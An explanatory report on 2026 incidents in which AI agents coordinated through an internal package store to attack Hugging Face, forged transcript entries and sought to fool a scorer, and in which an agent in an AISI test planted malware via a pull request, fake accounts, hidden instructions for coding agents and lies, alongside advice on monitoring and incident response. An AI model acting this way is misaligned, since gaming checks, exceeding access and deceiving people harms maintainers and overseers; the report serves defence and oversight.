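The agents all downloaded software packages from one internal store. It wasn't a code repository, but agents could leave text there for each other to read. Late on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

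This wasn't the first such board, and people at OpenAI had seen signs of the earlier ones:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board; the staff on call advise that the run needn't stop |
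| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down the package store; OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator rights, and replaces the store |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards, including the main one |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
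| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

### Roles and rules on the board

About ten hours after the main board began, its founder handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a manager and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

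Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. One recruit received permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath".

The agents also developed rules much like the claims, owners and approvals that operators set up for ordinary teams. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a plan, and shared files had owners. Agents set up personal mailboxes when the main list grew too long. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had posted keys for this by the end of 13 July. A supervisor who saw these messages might easily mistake them for the output of an approved system.

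The rules didn't always work. In one case, the owner of a shared file disappeared, and another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file from a backup. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none of them replied.

They did occasionally restrain the agents. One agent asked the board for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset and request access. It dropped the idea when another agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). At the time, the agents were still using a computer they had broken into.

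### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So instead of simply submitting the flag, they spent much of the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

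According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack grew out of this search. The agents sought material on Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. An AI classifier labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

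OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions. Its account overlaps with that of Wijk and colleagues, since most agents had both aims and a record of an earlier attempt could serve either. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, but their account better explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. It also means that an operator has to protect her checks as well as the answers to them.

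The agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Some saw no way to report the problem, and others decided it wasn't their job.

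An operator can at least give agents a simple way to report something suspicious, such as a dedicated issue page that a person reads every day. There have been too few cases to know how much this would help.

### Transcripts with false results

The agents also worked together to make their transcripts show false results. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with such false entries, about 7% of the roughly 1,300 they had. All were small tests and easy to recognise. The researchers might have missed more careful forgeries, though they would have expected to see some intermediate cases. Many agents also tried to remove earlier entries, apparently without success.

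OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers, unless the two reports refer to different logs. The agents' stated aim was almost always to fool the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people at OpenAI.

The agents were less open with Hugging Face. On 13 July, they used a stolen key to open a draft pull request in one of its private repositories. Opening it started a CI job that ran their code. They described the pull request as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". It was never merged, so a supervisor who checks only merged changes would miss an attack like this.

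### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was probably the best chance to intervene. Responders found both the board and the test behind it, but the run continued.

In early July, OpenAI treated the problem with the package store as a security flaw. It fixed the flaw, removed the agents' shared login, and limited the requests they could make to the store. But the leaders handling incidents didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Incident reports should therefore describe what the agents were doing together, as well as which weakness they used.

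OpenAI didn't end the attack either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down but don't know which. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, activity had already fallen sharply.

OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to its training and testing. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate.

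### What the investigators could not see

The independent researchers took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they saw date from 7 July or later. They didn't investigate the boards from May, how training had shaped the models, or what agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July.

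Their record was also incomplete. The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the store, so agents could have altered the board before it was copied. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.

They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described the draft pull request at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The main counts and the sequence of events are well supported, because OpenAI's report and the board itself confirm much of them, but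 the descriptions of motives are less certain.

### A failure of containment or of the models

Some evidence suggests that better containment would have prevented the incident. The agents could all write to one store that wasn't designed to keep users apart, and many had impossible tasks and enough budget to run for days. In preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran later, the rate at which a model broke into other systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

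Other evidence points to what the models tend to do when they get the chance. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, and two days later agents were using the new one as a message board again. They had at least two boards that day, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI also found that, in rare cases during training, some of its models had learned to use improvised channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases rose sharply.

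OpenAI has moved towards the second reading. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, but now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Problems continued after it tightened security. t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026) reports two further incidents in which OpenAI's agents tried to weaken the systems that monitored them.

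Both readings are partly right, but containment alone looks insufficient for models like these. The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it also shows how much depends on the set-up. The same reduction applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have left seven attackers. When agents share what they find, a few can be enough to draw in many others. In this attack, one agent produced the first working method, and hundreds of others joined after a second agent posted a copy.

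Incentives offer a further explanation. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, who found that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose success earns 1 point and both kinds of failure earn 0. An agent with an impossible task then gains from cheating if there is any chance the cheating will succeed. If being caught loses the agent 1 point, cheating with a chance q of success is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only when q is above 50%. If honestly reporting that the task is impossible also earns 0.2 points, cheating is the better option only when q is above 60%.

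This can't be the whole explanation, since the agents that volunteered for hopeless experiments were giving up their own chances. Most operators don't control training, where the incentives matter most, but they do decide what happens to an agent that reports failure. If their software restarts the agent with the same task until it reports success, they are recreating the conditions in which OpenAI's agents began to look for other ways out.

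### Signs to look for in a shared store

A shared store is anything that one agent can write to and another can read. Examples include the repository, issue pages, package stores, CI caches, test databases and error logs. The operator should list them all before she starts monitoring, because she probably watches the repository already and may have forgotten the others. She can then make a store read-only if agents don't need to change it.

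| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes where its task gives it no reason to | A tool saves temporary files there | Whether the same tool does this for every agent |
| A branch or package has an odd name, or no task or pull request | An agent abandoned its work | Whether any other agent has opened it |
| Text addresses other agents, asks for replies or assigns work | An approved manager agent wrote it | Whether the sender and the channel are on the approved list |
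| Agents with unrelated tasks suddenly start doing the same thing | A shared service failed, or somebody changed an instruction file | What each agent read just before it changed |

The search has to cover file, folder, branch and package names as well as contents, since all of these can carry text. It shouldn't depend on one exact phrase, because OpenAI's agents wrote things like "PLEASE_VOLUNTEER" and "SHARE_DETAILS", and others will use different words.

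Simple counts can help detect unapproved coordination. The relevant part of OpenAI's package store contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the message board. From a first look at a sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimated that less than 5% came from ordinary use. A daily count of new entries would have shown that something was badly wrong, even if nobody had read them.

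Similar behaviour is useful evidence of coordination because a supervisor can detect it without finding the channel the agents use. On the morning of 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. A chart of the outside sites that agents tried to reach would probably have shown the change. But similarity alone doesn't prove that agents are communicating, because copies of one model often have the same idea. Wijk and colleagues believe that two agents invented mailboxes separately, about five hours apart.

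The operator can narrow her search by looking first at agents that are stuck. Most of the tasks on OpenAI's board had never been solved by any model, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. An agent that has worked for hours on a task that usually takes twenty minutes is worth checking. It may only need a clearer description of the task. If nobody has ever completed the task, she should consider withdrawing it.

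She can also plant a decoy, such as a password that opens nothing and no task requires. If anyone uses it, she knows that an agent or an intruder has been searching where it shouldn't. Decoys cause few false alarms. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind. But a decoy catches only agents that look for passwords, and would miss two agents that quietly agree to approve each other's work.

### The cost of false alarms

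Suppose a team's agents produce 50,000 commands, comments, file changes and other events a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 500 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 42 hours, slightly more than five people could do in eight-hour days.

Real cases would also be hard to find among the false alarms. If five of the day's events were dangerous and the monitor caught four, only 4 of its 504 alerts would be real, or one in 126. People may then stop checking alerts carefully, as can happen with constant approval requests.

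| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Time to check them | Dangerous events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign, 1% false-alarm rate | 500 | 42 hours | 80% |
| One sign, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 50 | About 4 hours | Probably fewer than 80% |
| Two signs required, 1% each | 5 | 25 minutes | 64% |

The last row assumes that the two signs are independent, for both harmless and dangerous events. But one failed service could make many agents both write to odd places and behave alike, so there would be more false alarms than the row shows. The operator can combine signs for most alerts and let a few signs, such as the use of a decoy password, raise an alarm on their own. She can also group alerts by session. If 500 alerts come from 30 sessions, a person who spends ten minutes on each session can read them all in five hours.

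An agent can sort the alerts first, but it will make mistakes. When Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for agents that tried to warn people, it returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. It is safer to use a different model from the one being supervised. The agents being watched should not have access to the sorting agent or its instructions.

Under OpenAI's new rule, the staff on duty should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rightly makes pausing the default, since the staff who saw the board on 27 June let the run continue. But the rule works only if serious alerts are rare, because at 500 a day, one would arrive about every three minutes.

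### What to do after an alarm

The operator should decide on the order of her response in advance, because an attack can spread within hours:

1. Stop the agents.
2. Revoke their credentials.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Reconstruct what happened.
5. Notify the people affected.
6. Undo the damage.

She should stop every agent that can reach the suspicious channel, including those that seem innocent. She should first stop any script that restarts agents, or new ones will take their place. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reported on 23 July that the model family was shut down everywhere, but it found another copy on 29 July. An up-to-date list of running agents would make the shutdown much faster.

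Operators should then revoke credentials within minutes. They have to include every credential the agents could have read or created, not just those the agents are known to have used. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made. It also learned that agents in a separate run on 19 July had found key material left in the store by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator rights.

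Before anyone deletes a message or a branch, the operator should copy the shared stores, the session logs and the platform's own records to a place the agents can't reach. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when most actions happened, because their transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run. Logging the time of every action would have spared them much of that work.

Reconstructing what happened should start with all activity involving the channel. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers did not discover that agents had successfully falsified results until they received a fuller set of transcripts from agents that had used the board.

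They then tested how complete this set was by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six. A small team can use the same method. If an operator can trace only half of her sample, she is missing logs or agents.

If the agents may have touched somebody else's system, its owner needs to know at once, even if the reconstruction isn't finished, so that they can change passwords and look for damage. A short message with the times, accounts and addresses involved is enough at first. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, the two companies found that they had been separately investigating the same incident.

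Besides reverting commits, the operator should remove any text the agents left for later agents in instruction files, notes, caches and old branches. If the library's agents had arranged to approve each other's work, a person would also have to review every change they approved. The operator should also remove whatever led the agents to coordinate, such as an impossible task.

She can then restart two or three agents and watch the shared stores for a few days before she brings back the rest.

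## Handling agents in projects run by other people

A maintainer can't follow all of those steps when strangers' agents contribute to her project, because she doesn't control the agents and can't read their logs. She can save what the agents posted, warn people, and undo what she merged. If she blocks an account, the same agent may come back under another name.

A volunteer maintainer does most of the work. A stranger can have an agent write a pull request for very little money, and she then has to read it in her free time.

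### False accounts in a real project

In July 2026, an agent tried to plant malware in a project whose developers did not know the agent existed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

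| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case involved an agent running Mythos 5 that had failed to solve the task by permitted means. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, the agent searched GitHub for the software it thought the machine was downloading and mistakenly settled on myNetwork, a network-scanning program unconnected with the test. The agent opened a pull request that was described as a fix for a crash but contained hidden code for installing malware.

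It also tried other ways to get the code merged. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows several of them:

- The agent hid instructions for coding agents in an issue that looked like a bug report.
- It e-mailed two maintainers under invented names.
- It posted a fake bot message, meant for the next agent to read the page, which claimed that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged.

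Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, found the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied it and altered the code. Then, posting from a second account, the agent claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning shows that the agent delayed this comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

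SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the two accounts made Demir doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's developer then closed the pull request. The agent briefly had access to Demir's sandbox during the test, so anyone who repeats this check should use a sandbox that holds no passwords or private files.

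AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and its figures don't show how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. The set-up was unusually permissive. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly implied that the intended solution was forbidden, which made the task nearly impossible. These faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

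The model also seems to matter. Anthropic restarted the worst run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But a maintainer usually can't tell which model she is dealing with.

Telling an agent that it is dealing with real people may not stop it from attacking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

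### Why agreement between accounts proves little

The agent's second account helped it because people reasonably trust a conclusion more when several others have reached it independently. Suppose the maintainer thinks, after Demir's warning, that the code is equally likely to be harmless or malicious. Suppose also that an independent reader would call harmless code harmless 90% of the time and malicious code harmless 30% of the time. One favourable comment then makes the code three times as likely to be harmless as malicious, a 75% chance. Two make it nine times as likely, a 90% chance.

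An attacker will use their accounts to call the code harmless whether or not it is, so the comments are no evidence either way. If the maintainer mistakes two of these accounts for independent readers, her confidence that the code is harmless rises from 50% to 90% when it should stay at 50%. Ten accounts would provide no more evidence than two, and an agent can write ten comments almost as easily.

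GitHub counts an approval towards a required number only if the account has write access, so the agent's accounts couldn't have met a merge requirement by themselves. They could only persuade someone who did have access. A maintainer can protect herself by ignoring how many strangers agree and looking for something she can check, such as a line number or a test she can run. Demir's warning identified the hidden malware, which anyone could look for, while the second account claimed to have read the code but gave the maintainer no way to verify it.

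More than one agent may use the same account. An agent in AISI's test left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A maintainer who has built up some trust in an account may therefore be dealing with a different agent the next day.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An agent can make it unpleasant for a maintainer to refuse its work without breaking into anything. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. According to his blog, the project requires a person who understands each contribution, and it had reserved this simple task for newcomers. After he closed the request, the agent researched his past work and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.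 It later posted an apology.

The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The agent ran on OpenClaw with little supervision. Its personality file encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, which may help explain its reaction.

Outsiders can't verify the operator's account, because only the operator has the full logs. But even if the account is true, the operator let an agent publish under its own name without anyone reading the text first. Shambaugh had no way to stop the agent and didn't know whom to ask. Other maintainers may now hesitate to refuse an agent's work, especially if they use their real names.

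### What review costs volunteers

Suppose a volunteer has four hours a week for her project and needs thirty minutes to review a pull request properly, so she can review eight. If strangers' agents send her twelve more, reviewing those properly would take another six hours. Even if she can reject each one in five minutes, that takes an hour, which leaves her time to review only six of the others.

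For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they handle this. This appears to be the same survey as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The researchers e-mailed reviewers and developers from public projects and advertised on LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 60.7%, including 25.9% who called them a major problem.

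Respondents were also less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation, even when its tests passed:

| Type of change | Would probably accept if a person wrote it | Would probably accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

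Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the true effect of AI authorship, because the questions about AI always came after those about people and were specifically about additional human explanation.

Respondents rarely wanted to reject AI-written changes, but many set conditions before they would read them. About two thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague, generic description. A contributor can fix most of these problems before submitting the change, and can do so faster than a reviewer who doesn't know why the change exists.

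Newcomers may lose out too. A few respondents had switched to shorter, checklist-like feedback for pull requests that looked like unedited AI output. One of them still helped genuine newcomers, but first asked them to show that they understood the change. A beginner who used AI but wanted to learn could easily get a curt reply and give up before having a chance to show this.

The survey didn't separate the burden on volunteers from the burden on paid staff, and it recorded people's impressions rather than the hours they spent. It supports the claim that many reviewers feel this pressure, but it can't show how many hours agents add to the average volunteer's work.

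### Rules that projects set

Few popular projects seem to have formal rules about AI. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

| Rule | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-written code | Maintainers can close a pull request without debating its quality | It mostly excludes people who admit to using AI, since nobody can reliably identify the rest |
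| Disclosure | Reviewers know which changes need extra care | An agent or its operator can simply say nothing |
| A named responsible person | Maintainers have someone to question and to ask for repairs | An agent can invent the person |
| Limits on new contributors | They work regardless of who or what wrote the code | They also keep out honest beginners |

Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-written contributions in 2024. The Linux kernel instead asks contributors to disclose their use of AI and holds a person responsible for each change. Matplotlib also requires a person who understands the change. For most projects, disclosure and a responsible person are probably better than a ban. They address what reviewers in the survey said they lacked, and they give honest contributors no reason to hide their use of AI. A small project with no time to question contributors may reasonably prefer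 a ban because it is simpler.

None of these rules would reliably stop an agent like the one in AISI's test, which lied about who it was. They mainly help by reducing the number of careless contributions, which gives maintainers more time to examine the rest.

GitHub provides several tools for enforcing such rules:

- A maintainer can close a pull request, lock its discussion so that outsiders can't comment, or block an account.
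- She can temporarily limit comments, issues and pull requests to accounts more than a day old, to people who have contributed before, or to collaborators. The limit can last up to six months.
- Since February 2026, she has been able to restrict pull requests to collaborators or switch them off entirely.
- She can require approval before CI runs on outsiders' code. If the rule covers only first-time contributors, an agent could get a harmless spelling correction merged first and then avoid the check.

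### How open a project should stay

The argument for restriction is that a project can have plenty of code but too few reviewers. Volunteers who spend their evenings reviewing careless pull requests may quit, leaving nobody to check the code. Tight limits also give attackers fewer ways in. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

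But one of those vigilant people was an outsider. Demir had found myNetwork while looking for something to add to his job applications. If the project had allowed comments only from previous contributors, he couldn't have posted his warning there. The same limit would have kept out the agent's new accounts, so it isn't clear that the project would have been less safe. Still, a project should consider the loss of outside scrutiny before adopting such a limit.

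Restrictions also affect many people. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 48.98% of all contributors but made only 1.73% of commits. A project that shuts them out loses little code at first, but it may find it harder to recruit maintainers later.

Another study they cite, by Afroz and colleagues, estimates that the merge rate for one-time contributors is 18.18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. These contributors may be sending worse code, or maintainers may have become warier of strangers. If wariness is the cause, honest newcomers are already less likely to get their code merged because of other people's agents.

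A sensible compromise is to restrict pull requests before restricting comments, and to set an end date for any limit. The project can ask newcomers to describe a change in an issue before writing it, since a person can judge a short proposal in a minute or two. It should also keep a private address for security reports open to everyone. Cline left a stranger's correct warning unanswered for more than a month.

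### If a maintainer suspects a group of agents

A maintainer can protect the project without first proving that an account belongs to an agent. She can judge the account's code and conduct by the same standards whether a person or an agent is behind it.

1. She should stop the merge, turn off auto-merge for that pull request, and tell the other maintainers. Her own coding agents should stay away from the discussion, since it may contain prompt injections.
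2. She should save the pull request, its commits and all the comments with their times. The agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity after Demir challenged it.
3. She can then look for links between the accounts: similar creation dates, the same unusual phrases, no earlier work, or sudden support for one another's pull requests. These signs are only suggestive. A teacher may have sent a whole class to the project, for example.
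4. She can ask one question that requires an understanding of the change, such as why it needs to contact an outside address. A good answer doesn't prove that a person wrote it, but a missing or evasive one is a sufficient reason to close the pull request. If the accounts keep arguing, she should stop replying.
5. If the code looks malicious, someone with experience should examine it in an isolated environment. She can also close the pull request without finding out, because a volunteer doesn't owe a stranger an investigation.
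6. She should close it with a short, factual reason, then block the accounts and report them to the platform. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that GitHub suspended the fake accounts in Demir's case under its rules on deceptive behaviour and hacking.
7. She should check the project's other issues, recent e-mails and related repositories for further attempts. If anyone merged or ran the code, she should treat it as a break-in: revoke the credentials it could have reached, revert the change and warn users.

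If more accounts keep arriving, the maintainer can limit interaction for a few days while she works through the list. She should also let people she has blocked appeal to another maintainer. If an agent attacks her personally, the project should answer on her behalf with one short statement, so she doesn't have to face it alone.

### Before sending an agent to somebody else's project

An operator can avoid most of these problems by doing the checking herself before a volunteer sees anything.

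1. She should read the project's rules and respect a ban. If the rules don't mention agents, she should ask first.
2. She should choose a problem that the maintainers want solved, and leave tasks reserved for newcomers to people who want to learn from them.
3. The agent should work in a private copy, without a credential that lets it post in public. A written instruction isn't enough, as OpenAI's unauthorised pull request showed.
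4. She should read the change, run it and rewrite the description until it is short and specific. If she can't explain the change without the agent's help, she shouldn't send it.
5. She should submit it under her own name and disclose what the agent did, in the form the project asks for. If she uses a separate account for the agent, its profile should name her and give a way to reach her.
6. She should send one pull request and wait for the result before she sends another. If she runs ten agents, the limit should apply to all of them together.
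7. She should answer the reviewers' questions herself. Her agents must not support one another's work, contact maintainers privately or write about them.
8. If the maintainers refuse the change, she should accept that and stop the agent from trying again under another account. If they merge it, she should remain available to repair it.

She can also track how long she spends preparing each contribution and how long the maintainers seem to spend on it. If a change took her five minutes and led to an hour of questions, she should do more of the work herself next time, or offer the project something it needs more, such as money or help with testing.
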